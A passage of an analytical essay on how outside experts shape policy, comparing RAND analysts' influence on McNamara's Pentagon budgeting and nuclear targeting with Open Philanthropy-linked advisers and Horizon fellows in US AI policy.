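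The book's effect is hard to separate from the effect of hiring people from RAND. Anyone in the Pentagon could have bought the book for $9.50 in 1960, but they would have had to learn the method and persuade their colleagues to use it, while recruits from RAND could start at once. The previous Secretary, Thomas Gates, had at most a year to act on the book without its authors, which is too short to show what it could have achieved alone.

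McNamara chose people for loyalty as well as ability. He called the Office of International Security Affairs, where the RAND economist Henry Rowen worked, one of the department's most significant posts. Its first head under him was Paul Nitze, who favoured more aggressive steps in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. McNamara told Nitze to "just keep your sticky fingers out of foreign policy" and eventually removed him. *Civilian Control* reports that McNamara trusted the later heads and wanted them to follow the administration's foreign policy rather than set their own.

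Nitze's removal complicates any comparison between an official's views and those of his staff. Even if McNamara had hired people at random, he would have ended up with a like-minded office by keeping those who agreed with him. A historian who studies only the analysts who stayed for years will find much agreement and could mistake it for influence.

The replacement test assumes a runner-up, which consultants such as William Kaufmann and Daniel Ellsberg may not have had. Kaufmann advised the Pentagon while he held a post at MIT, and nobody had to create a vacancy for him. If McNamara had not consulted Kaufmann, he might not have consulted anyone else instead. The fair comparison may then be with an office that had one fewer adviser.

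By 1967 the government had academics in senior posts well beyond the Pentagon. That year, as Enthoven remembered it, President Johnson invited him to lunch with officials from several departments because he wanted to know why intellectuals disliked him. Johnson hadn't told them the reason for the invitation, and they decided that what they had in common was that they were all young PhDs he had appointed.

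### Buchanan's move from CSET

Matheny held senior White House positions from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how he hired Buchanan. Matheny used an IPA assignment, a temporary government post for someone who stays employed by a university or nonprofit. These assignments are named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.

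1. The White House wanted a skill that the government finds hard to recruit. Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and Matheny wanted him to help write the administration's AI policies.
2. Buchanan took leave from his professorship at Georgetown University but remained its employee. Georgetown went on paying his salary and benefits.
3. The government reimbursed Georgetown at the end of each month.
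4. Buchanan worked for the White House. By his own account he answered only to President Biden and the senior staff there.

Records show that the government paid for Buchanan's work as a White House adviser, although he stayed on the payroll of CSET's university and Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding. Someone who overlooked the third step could easily conclude that a donor was paying for him.

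Open Philanthropy's funding mattered earlier, because it supported the think tank where Buchanan did his research and where Matheny could see it. Air Force funding had done the same for Hitch and Enthoven. A funder can affect government hiring without paying any officials, by making certain people easy to find when a job opens.

Donors also choose whom to support, and as the Washington Examiner points out, they often back people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that for his "entire career" he had worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, neither Open Philanthropy nor Matheny needed to give him that aim.

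The replacement test is hard to pass in this case. If Buchanan had turned the job down, Matheny might well have asked another researcher from CSET or the same circle. Buchanan's White House work included the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and a similar colleague could have supported them too. The choice of Matheny may therefore have mattered more than his choice of Buchanan, since an official with different former colleagues would have called someone else.

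The route does not belong to one party. Buchanan noted that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts.

### The first Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known placement fellowship in AI policy and pays its fellows' salaries itself. The 1970 Act allows nonprofits to do this for people working in Congress or federal agencies. The host office gets a specialist without spending its own budget.

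The Horizon fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until it could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He said even then Open Philanthropy took no active role in screening, training or placing them.

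Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host offices of the 15 people in that first group, most of whom did not go into government. The budget comes to just under $200,000 per person.

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only three of the ten AI fellows went to a government office. After a master's programme at Stanford, one joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's computer networks. Another, a physicist who had worked at the chip company NVIDIA, went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office. The third, who had advised start-ups on selling to the government, went to a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

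Three people are too few to have much influence in Washington, but the seven who went to think tanks such as Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET may matter later. Matheny recruited Buchanan from this kind of organisation. A year at one gives a newcomer publications and contacts, and makes them a plausible candidate for the next government job.

By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Not all of them worked mainly on AI. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions, and the committee later hired that fellow full-time. A fellowship can let a host try out a potential employee for free, and it can start the fellow's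 career in government.

Offices have a reason to play down what their fellows do, since few senators want to be seen letting a donor's fellow write their bills. But Politico found photographs of at least two Horizon fellows inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and chief executives. They worked for Heinrich and for Senator Mike Rounds. The photographs show that the fellows had access to an important discussion, but not that they influenced it, since many people in the room presumably changed nothing.

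### Whether the programme selects for beliefs

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both say they do not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 gives a slightly different impression, because it invited applications from people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology, among others. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico reported on the fellowship, the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about it.

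These statements don't contradict each other. A programme can tell people with a certain interest that they are welcome and then ignore that interest when it reads their applications. But the invitation may still affect who gets in, because it may affect who applies. If 80 of 100 equally able applicants share the funder's concern, a committee that ignores beliefs and picks 15 people will, on average, pick 12 who share it. Horizon could therefore be truthful about its screening and still produce a group that mostly shares the funder's concern.

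Open Philanthropy's name may have had a similar effect without any special wording. The funder announced the first group under the heading of "our Technology Policy Fellowship", and people who knew the organization would have known about its interest in catastrophe. The document's date does not show who read it, since the first fellows were starting their placements that summer.

The 15 biographies give a rough idea of the result. Three of the fellows had worked at organisations that study threats to humanity's long-term future: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Center on Long-Term Risk. All three went to think tanks. None of the fellows placed in a federal agency or Congress listed a job at such an organisation.

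Some of the others had worked on the present-day harms that the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji feared Washington would neglect. One had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Another had worked on bias and AI at the Census Bureau. Biographies list jobs rather than beliefs, so they would not show that a physicist privately worried about extinction, but they are evidence against the idea that the first group came from one narrow circle.

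Beliefs also matter at the next stage, when fellows and offices pair up. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. That answers the charge that it targets powerful senators, but it also leaves more room for fellows and offices to choose each other because they already agree, which would make the fellows look more influential than they are.

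### When the alternative is an empty desk

An office that accepts a free fellow might otherwise have had no AI specialist at all, whereas a paid post would have gone to someone else, possibly with similar views. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown because Washington had so few staff who understood technology.

In the first invented example, the chance of adoption was 58 per cent with the placed analyst and 57 per cent with the runner-up. If there is no runner-up and nobody else in the office argues for the policy, the chance without the analyst falls to 50 per cent, so the analyst raises it by eight percentage points instead of one.

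Without a fellow, however, the official would still get advice. Zwetsloot argued that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He said he would prefer permanent staff and hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. If he is right about lobbyists, a fellow's advice should be compared with a company's. On a question such as licensing, where OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic disagreed in public, the result of that comparison would depend on which company reached the office first.

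Other fellowships could also fill these posts. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fund technology fellows in Congress too. The programmes draw on some of the same people. One of Open Philanthropy's first 15 fellows had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation. Another had already worked with CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and the new fellowship sent her back to it. For people like these, Open Philanthropy may have affected who funded their policy careers more than the careers themselves.

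Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who co-wrote the AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to the one that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recently built in Washington, and described both as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". The comparison suggests that private money was already shaping the supply of technology staff before Horizon existed. This weakens the claim that Horizon was unusual but strengthens the general complaint about private funding.

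### Conflicts of interest and influence

Critics of these appointments claim that the staff had a conflict of interest, because they had ties to someone who could gain from their work, and that the staff changed policy. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a fellow with a serious conflict may have no effect on a senator who has already decided how to vote.

Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers where their backers could conceivably gain. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that its fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the arrangement was wrong by Stretton's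 standard as soon as a fellow started work on AI, even if no one's vote changed.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had a narrower objection, that paying fellows through Horizon obscured where the money came from. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, using a seemingly independent foundation to fund foreign policy staff in Congress. Full disclosure of the funding would meet his objection but not Stretton's.

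The replies were mostly about motives. Levine called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were after money, and Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Both statements could be true and there could still be a conflict of interest. Judges are expected to step aside from cases involving companies they own shares in, however honest they are, because the public can't inspect their motives.

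Raji feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licensing that only a few companies could cope with. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. She could be right about the effects of licensing even if the fellows played no part in introducing it.

Senator Ted Cruz combined the two claims in 2024 letters to federal agencies, which objected to the Biden administration's use of the 1970 Act to hire people for AI policy. He wrote of "reasonable concerns" that the fellows were shaping policy for the benefit of their organisations' funders, and named Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. He also said that large AI companies were, in effect, influencing the administration "from the inside". The funding and job titles are good evidence of a possible conflict of interest, but much weaker evidence that a company got a policy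 it would not otherwise have got.

Moskovitz did have money at stake. He invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic also came to support the chip restrictions that Buchanan had worked on. But the letter that the Washington Examiner cites as evidence of this dates from after Trump took office in 2025, when the restrictions had been in place for some time. It shows that the company liked the policy, but it is little evidence of why the government adopted it.

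Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and said he answered only to the president and senior staff. These statements directly address the suggestion that CSET or its donor gave him orders, but they don't show whether he changed policy. An adviser who took instructions only from the White House could still have brought in ideas he had developed at CSET, and the Act exists so that academics can bring their expertise into government.

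In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This made the later arrangement look better, but it has no bearing on whether Buchanan's earlier appointment to the White House influenced policy.

### From government back to think tanks and companies

People also move from government to think tanks. After leaving the White House in 2022, Matheny went to RAND, where he could decide how to spend Open Philanthropy's two 2023 grants. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with a say in who sits on the company's board. Jeff Alstott, who wrote the licensing plan, also moved from the White House to RAND.

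The analysts of 1961 had made similar moves. Rowen returned to RAND as its president, and Hitch went on to lead the University of California. RAND depended heavily on government contracts, so Rowen's knowledge of the Pentagon was valuable there. Unlike Rowen and Hitch, Matheny took one of his new roles at a company that the government might regulate.

Such a move could affect policy before it happens, because an official who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason to avoid annoying it. RAND's spokesman said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee", which would remove the most obvious incentive. Matheny also joined the trust more than a year after leaving the White House. Later jobs are poor evidence of what an official was trying to do in government, because an organisation that shares an official's views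 is a natural place to go next, whether or not anyone had the move in mind beforehand.

Moves like these also make it harder to say who was inside government and who was outside. When Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee in 2023, he spoke as the head of a think tank, but he was also a recent White House official whom Congress had reason to take seriously. The same recommendation from someone who had never served in government might have received less attention. If so, a government job may have some of its effect after the person leaves, because people give more weight to what a former official writes.

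## Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon

In the early 1950s RAND's analysts held no posts under the Secretary of Defense, but they had the Air Force's attention. Their study of where to base its bombers is the closest RAND's history comes to a test of whether a document alone can influence policy.

### The bomber-basing study

The Air Force wanted bases close to the Soviet Union. The RAND paper *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, explaining why to the Senate. He said that a bomber that had to refuel in the air two or three times would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20, so the Air Force would have to be five or six times larger.

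RAND began its study of strategic air bases in 1951 to answer questions from Air Force headquarters, and in 1952 Vandenberg asked for faster work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered four distances from a base: to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to its own supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. A base near its targets is usually near the enemy as well, so the study counted the bombers the Air Force would probably lose on the ground along with the costs of fuel, supply and range.

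This could reverse Vandenberg's conclusion. For example, if 100 bombers at close bases could each fly 15 missions a month and 100 at distant bases could each fly only three, the close force would fly 1,500 missions a month and the distant force 300. But if a surprise attack destroyed 90 of the close bombers, the remaining ten could fly only 150.

RAND's analysts briefed Air Force headquarters and several commands before publishing the full report in April 1954. If *Time* was right that the study persuaded the Pentagon to give up vulnerable overseas bases, the analysts changed an expensive policy without joining the government.

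The Air Force seems to have paid less attention to the wider lesson that it should choose weapons able to survive an attack. In September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* described American bombers as "soft and concentrated", meaning they stood unprotected on a small number of bases. About half were ready to take off within 15 minutes, so their survival depended on warning. The Air Force was still asking for more of them, and it also wanted a new bomber, the B-70. Enthoven told American Heritage that the Pentagon civilians who opposed the B-70 relied mainly on RAND's studies. RAND may have persuaded the Air Force to move its bombers while advising from outside, but using RAND's work against a bomber the generals wanted required a Secretary willing to overrule them.

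The study's influence came partly from its circumstances. The Air Force paid for it, its chief of staff was impatient to see it, and the authors could explain it in person. An unsolicited report sent without a briefing might have achieved much less.

### How PPBS worked

McNamara was not the first Secretary to want control of the budget. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) describes how the Joint Chiefs ignored the spending ceiling that the first Secretary, James Forrestal, was supposed to enforce, and gave him separate budgets. Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library that until 1961 the Secretary received separate recommendations for forces and budgets.

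PPBS put the two together. For nuclear weapons, the yearly cycle worked roughly like this:

1. The Secretary's staff grouped programmes by purpose, whichever service owned them. The Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines both belonged to "Program Package I", the forces for attacking the Soviet Union in a general war. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, was answering a request for his views on every major programme in that package. He was chairman of the Joint Chiefs.
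2. The staff estimated what each programme would cost to buy and to run over five years.
3. The Secretary's office wrote a Draft Presidential Memorandum, which recommended forces for several years ahead and gave the reasons and the cost.
4. The services and the Joint Chiefs commented on the draft. The Secretary made his decisions, and they replied with a list of the issues they still disputed. *The Role and Functions of the Secretary of Defense* (1968), a Pentagon paper, sets out these stages.
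5. The final memorandum determined what went into the five-year programme and the next budget.

The third step gave the civilians a large advantage, because the services had to respond to a proposal that the Secretary's staff had already written. According to an unpublished history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020), this differed significantly from the later system, in which the services wrote their own programmes first.

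Enthoven's systems analysis office examined the services' proposals. In a television interview, Enthoven said that McNamara had made it responsible for understanding the forces, budgets and requirements of both the United States and the Soviet Union. One day his analysts could hear from the US Air Force that pilots needed 25 hours of flying a month, and the next day find that Soviet pilots flew very little. They also asked how a Soviet army of two million could field 175 divisions when an American army of one million had 16. When they counted soldiers and weapons instead of divisions, NATO and the Warsaw Pact looked about equal in central Europe.

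The office also narrowed disputes. When McNamara was considering a defence against Soviet missiles, he told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through their calculations together and either agree or write down why they didn't. They started with dozens of disagreements, most of which turned out to make little difference to the result. The most important question, how the Soviet Union would react, had received very little attention.

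McNamara was sometimes keener on the method than the analysts were. In 1961 Enthoven, who had come from RAND, advised him not to demand every study done in the department, because people would press the authors to distort them. McNamara demanded them anyway and told Enthoven it was his job to keep them honest. Open access to studies became one of the system's basic rules.

### A bomber wing or 250 missiles

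The September 1961 memorandum contains a good example of the method. The Air Force wanted another wing of 45 B-52 bombers, and McNamara compared it with two alternatives that had the same five-year cost, about $1.4 billion.

| Weapon | Five-year cost of one | Number for about $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wing of B-52s, with tanker aircraft and Skybolt missiles | $1.4 billion | 1 |
| Minuteman missile in a protected silo | $5.5 million | 250 |
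| Polaris submarine with 16 missiles | About $230 million | 6 |

McNamara expected to save $930 million by buying six submarines instead of the ten the Navy wanted. The memorandum does not state the price of one submarine, but it can be calculated from these figures.

McNamara then compared what the three could do for the same cost and recommended against the bomber wing. Most of the important targets were fixed, unprotected and in known locations, which suited missiles. Missiles would also arrive sooner, and those in silos or submarines could wait out an attack, whereas bombers had to take off early or risk destruction.

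The next question was how many missiles to buy. Enthoven called his answer a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. On a graph of targets destroyed against spending, the line rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the first missiles have already hit everything worth hitting. McNamara wrote that the forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years than those he proposed and would destroy very little extra. Enthoven later wrote a book with K. Wayne Smith, *How Much Is Enough?*, about the controversies over this way of setting defence budgets.

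His own tables only partly support this. They show the estimated percentage of each kind of target that American forces would destroy in 1967 after a Soviet surprise attack.

| Target | Median case, McNamara's force | Median case, services' force | Pessimistic case, McNamara's force | Pessimistic case, services' force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in cities | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
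| Support airfields | 72 | 96 | 7 | 78 |
| Unprotected long-range missile sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| Protected long-range missile sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The extra $10 billion bought nothing against cities, but it bought a good deal against Soviet airfields and unprotected missile sites if the war went badly. Striking Soviet forces was the first purpose McNamara gave for his own programme. He judged the pessimistic case unlikely, which was reasonable, but another Secretary could have accepted every number in the table and still bought more missiles. This is consistent with Enthoven's view of analysis. He said that it should inform judgement and help people avoid bad answers, and that the problems he worked on had no best answer.

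### How the Minuteman force reached 1,000

The size of the Minuteman force is a hard test of the analysts' influence because the services, the White House and the Budget Bureau all argued over it. The figures below exclude a proposed mobile version of the missile.

| When | Whose figure | Minutemen in the planned force |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Air Force, for 1967 | 2,300 |
| September 1961 | McNamara, for 1967 | 900 |
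| September 1961 | McNamara, for 1969 | 1,100 |
| Before late 1963 | Pentagon projection for 1969 | 1,300 |
| Late 1963 | McNamara, for 1969 | 1,200 |
| Budget for fiscal 1968 | McNamara | 1,000 |

The final number was much closer to McNamara's first plan than to the Air Force's, which looks like a victory for the analysts. McNamara's analysis impressed the White House reviewers in 1961. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, listed under General Maxwell Taylor's name, reports that it had "convinced all of us" who reviewed it that the country did not need larger forces. The memorandum calls the change from the previous year's budget "literally revolutionary".

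The analysts had not yet studied the size of the Army, so McNamara had no comparable case for it. The reviewers argued over whether it should have 14 or 16 divisions, and the memorandum warns that a better analysis might lead to an entirely different number.

Most of the reviewers thought McNamara's missile force was too big. They pointed out that the analysis he used against the Air Force also suggested that fewer missiles would be enough.

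McNamara also had allies in the military. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minutemen and the Joint Chiefs together recommended 300. McNamara chose 100, and the heads of the Army and the Navy had each recommended no more than 100. The Navy wanted more Polaris submarines than McNamara did, so it had its own reasons for wanting fewer Air Force missiles. A Secretary without RAND's analysts could have found support for the same number.

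The best evidence that the analysis did not fix the total comes from Carl Kaysen, a White House aide. According to the State Department's *October 1963* list of documents, on 25 October he sent McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, his comments on McNamara's latest memorandum. In the note, which the department has published, Kaysen compared the arguments with the numbers over three years.

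| Year of the plan | Main reason for the force | Total American ballistic missiles planned | High-urgency Soviet targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Striking Soviet forces in a controlled way | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963 | Being certain of destroying Soviet society in retaliation | 1,972 | 750 |

The reasons changed and the list of urgent targets shrank by more than a third, but the force stayed about the same size, as we would expect if the reasons were meant to justify a size already chosen. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might regard the numbers as "the minimum the Services will accept". He also suspected that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by changing the reasons and keeping the figures.

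Kaysen thought the same arguments could justify 950 Minutemen instead of 1,200. The case for 1,200 relied on six things going wrong at once, such as Soviet defences improving and American missiles proving less reliable. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all six was one in 64.

In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, made a similar case to President Johnson. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he used the Pentagon's own test, the ability to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 per cent of Soviet industry after absorbing a first strike. The table gives the Pentagon's estimates for 1969, including the rest of the American force.

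| Minutemen | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

In the expected case, the United States could pass the test without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, the smallest force in the table that passes is 1,000, the number the government eventually built. This match does not show that the calculation produced the decision. McNamara was still planning for 1,200 when his staff made the table, and the calculation does not explain why the test was 30 per cent rather than 25. Someone who already had a force of about 1,000 in mind could have picked a test to suit it.

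There are also direct signs of bargaining. After the Joint Chiefs complained to McNamara in September 1961 about the loss of older bombers, he put five wings of B-47s back into his plan. Gordon listed the arguments against his own proposal, including that the other Chiefs had agreed to McNamara's figure and that a budget with no further build-up would be hard to sell to Congress and the public. Kaysen did not want to give a target to "Goldwaterism", a reference to Barry Goldwater, the Republican senator who ran against Johnson in 1964. Kaysen later said in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Kennedy's campaign claims about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour had played some part in how officials approached the decisions. Yet McNamara's memorandum put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers in 1961 at only 25 to 50.

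Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, a history of Kennedy's missile programme, examines both the politics and the military purpose of the build-up. The White House papers strongly support a political explanation, at least for the lower limit on the size of the force. Officials who accepted the Pentagon's calculations still couldn't get the missile force down to 950, and their reasons mostly concerned the Chiefs, Congress and voters.

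The analysts probably had more effect on the upper limit. McNamara had to explain why he was refusing the Air Force more than half of what it wanted, and it was more convincing to say that the extra missiles would destroy almost nothing than that the country couldn't afford them. Splitting the difference between 900 and 2,300 would have given him 1,600. By December 1964, when McNamara sent Johnson his next plan, *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara, 1964), the argument was about much smaller numbers. The copy at the National Security Archive lists the size of the missile force as one of six major issues and prices another 200 Minutemen at $1.3 billion over five years. For the fiscal 1968 budget, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping the force at 1,000.

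### Why a method is easier to trace than a position

Many people wanted fewer Minuteman missiles, for many reasons, so the number alone is weak evidence of who influenced McNamara. The methods are better evidence, because far fewer people would have compared a bomber wing with 250 missiles at equal five-year cost, or plotted extra spending against extra targets destroyed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a Secretary's memorandum would contain such comparisons 80 per cent of the time if he had hired from RAND and 10 per cent if he had not. Finding them would then multiply the odds that RAND's people brought the method by eight. If a recommendation of 100 Minutemen were 60 per cent likely with them and 50 per cent likely without them, finding it would multiply the odds that they influenced the number by only 1.2.

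*Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) is about how to plan defence. Enthoven and Rowen were RAND economists writing for other economists, so they felt free to use technical language. Few officials would have learned systems analysis from the paper, but within a year or so both men were working for McNamara.

The method was not wholly RAND's own. Hammond, writing at RAND, said in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration* that few, if any, of the techniques were new, and attributed part of their impact to how far analysts had developed some of them. People from outside RAND could also use them. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes the work of Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who worked for the Pentagon's research director in some rivalry with the systems analysts. Kent spent most of a year studying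 how to limit the damage from a Soviet attack and found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence for less than the defence cost. The book credits his study with shifting policy towards missiles that could survive and retaliate, which Enthoven's office also favoured. Kent's success suggests that, once McNamara had adopted the method, the government could have reached some of the same conclusions without RAND's recruits. It doesn't show that the Pentagon would have adopted the method without them, because by then an officer who wanted McNamara's attention had good reason to argue in terms of cost.

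### Beyond the Pentagon

McNamara brought the analysts their first civilian problems. When the president put him on a cabinet committee on imports of residual oil, a fuel for power stations, he asked Hitch and Enthoven to analyze the economics. Coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on imports to protect jobs in Appalachia. The two economists calculated that each job protected would cost electricity users in the Northeast at least $12,000 a year, and probably many times that.

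They also expected nuclear power to make the question irrelevant within a few years. Enthoven would have allowed more imports, but the government did nothing and everyone forgot the study. In 1959 he had taken RAND's unused studies as a sign that the Defense Department was badly organised, but this study also went unused, even though a cabinet member had requested it.

In 1965 the Johnson administration extended PPBS to most other departments. Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019) notes that Roland McKean, who had written *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* with Hitch, had already become less optimistic about it. In a paper they worked on in 1963 and 1964, while Hitch was running PPBS in the Pentagon, McKean and James Schlesinger warned that the system could centralise control and suppress alternatives. Because McKean and Hitch had come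 to see PPBS differently, their book alone can't explain how Hitch applied it.

The government could order every department to use PPBS at once, but it could not supply them all with trained analysts as quickly. *Program Analysis Revisited* (Novick, 1971) called recruiting and training analysts the "largest single problem" in applying programme analysis. Novick worked at RAND, which had an interest in the demand for analysts, but he did not think that supplying them would be enough. He found that managers did not ask for analytical studies unless they were in a crisis, whereas McNamara had asked for them constantly. In 1970 Rowen, by then RAND's president, set up a graduate school there to train more analysts.

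## Nuclear targeting and the no-cities doctrine

McNamara's analysts could work out how many missiles to buy without settling where to aim them. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the United States' plan for nuclear war, set the targets. The version in force in the spring of 1961 called for one enormous attack. Its replacement in August 1962 let the president strike Soviet military forces and spare the cities, at least at first. Former RAND analysts had argued for this no-cities doctrine inside the Pentagon, and enough of the paperwork is now public to trace the idea's development month by month.

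### The plan McNamara inherited

The first plan, SIOP-62, took effect on 1 April 1961. Planners at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, had about four months to write it under the command's leader, General Thomas Power. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes a plan to launch all available nuclear forces. It had 16 options, but they differed in how much warning the forces would get. Option 1 immediately launched the weapons on alert, and option 16 assumed 28 hours to launch everything.

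Ellsberg drafted a question to the Joint Chiefs about how many people the plan would kill, and a White House aide, Robert Komer, sent it in President Kennedy's name. Ellsberg (2023) recalled that the answer was 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million within six months.

Others had objected to the plan before McNamara's staff did. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the complaints of George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who thought the planners had set their damage requirements so high that they would need far too many weapons. He also asked why the whole force had to attack when the weapons on alert would do so much damage by themselves. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and the Pacific complained about the number of civilians the plan would kill. Thomas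 Gates, in one of his last memos as Secretary, told the Chiefs to keep refining the plan.

Kistiakowsky even questioned the plan's "essentially counterforce character". Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, and the Air Force already believed in it. SIOP-62 gave high priority to bomber bases and missile sites, but it offered no option to attack them while deliberately sparing the cities. Power saw no need for such an option, and he told the Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing instructions would do for the next plan as well.

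### Why spare an enemy's cities?

The no-cities doctrine was based on the idea that the two sides in a nuclear war might still bargain after the fighting began.

1. If the Soviet Union attacks, the United States fires at Soviet bombers, missiles and submarine bases, and avoids cities.
2. It holds back a reserve of weapons that the Soviet Union can't destroy.
3. The reserve threatens the surviving Soviet cities, so Soviet leaders have a reason not to use their remaining weapons on American ones.
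4. Both governments still have something to lose, which gives them a reason to stop.

A plan that destroys Moscow in the first hour removes the Soviet Union's reason to spare American cities. But the no-cities doctrine works only if the American reserve force and the communications that control it survive. Soviet leaders must also notice that the United States is sparing their cities, even when bombs are falling on nearby airfields, and then choose to fight the same way.

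RAND analysts had been discussing nuclear targets for some time. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether the United States should aim at cities or military forces, and whether counterforce attacks were necessary or feasible. They thanked more than 30 colleagues for advice, including Enthoven, Hitch, Kaufmann and Bernard Brodie, one of RAND's best-known strategists. Kaufmann later developed the case for sparing cities. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, the idea originally came from Brodie.

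The paper was more than a year old when Power's staff began writing SIOP-62, yet they still planned an all-out attack. This is some evidence that RAND's writing was not enough to change the war plan while its analysts stayed in California. As with Hitch and McKean's book, though, Gates had too little time left in office for a fair test, and the first plan was rushed.

### Two briefings in two weeks

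McNamara heard the case against counterforce first. On 26 January 1961, five days after he took office, the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed him on WSEG-50, a report it had finished in December 1960. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the group told him that counterforce could not be relied on to keep damage to the United States at an acceptable level, even if the United States struck first. Each side would be able to keep a force that the other could not destroy.

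The group therefore recommended a secure retaliatory force and better means of fighting local wars locally, so that fewer disputes would bring a nuclear threat. This suited the Navy, whose missile submarines were very hard to find. The argument also reached the White House in March, when Chapla (1961), a colonel on the Joint Staff, sent the report's summary to the president's national security adviser.

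McNamara then visited Strategic Air Command to hear about the war plan. Weapons and Warfare dates the visit to 3 February and says he left determined to change nuclear policy. On 10 February Kaufmann gave him the counterforce briefing, which Hitch and Enthoven had arranged. The concept was new to McNamara, according to this account. It puts "a few weeks" between the visit and the briefing, although the dates it gives are a week apart.

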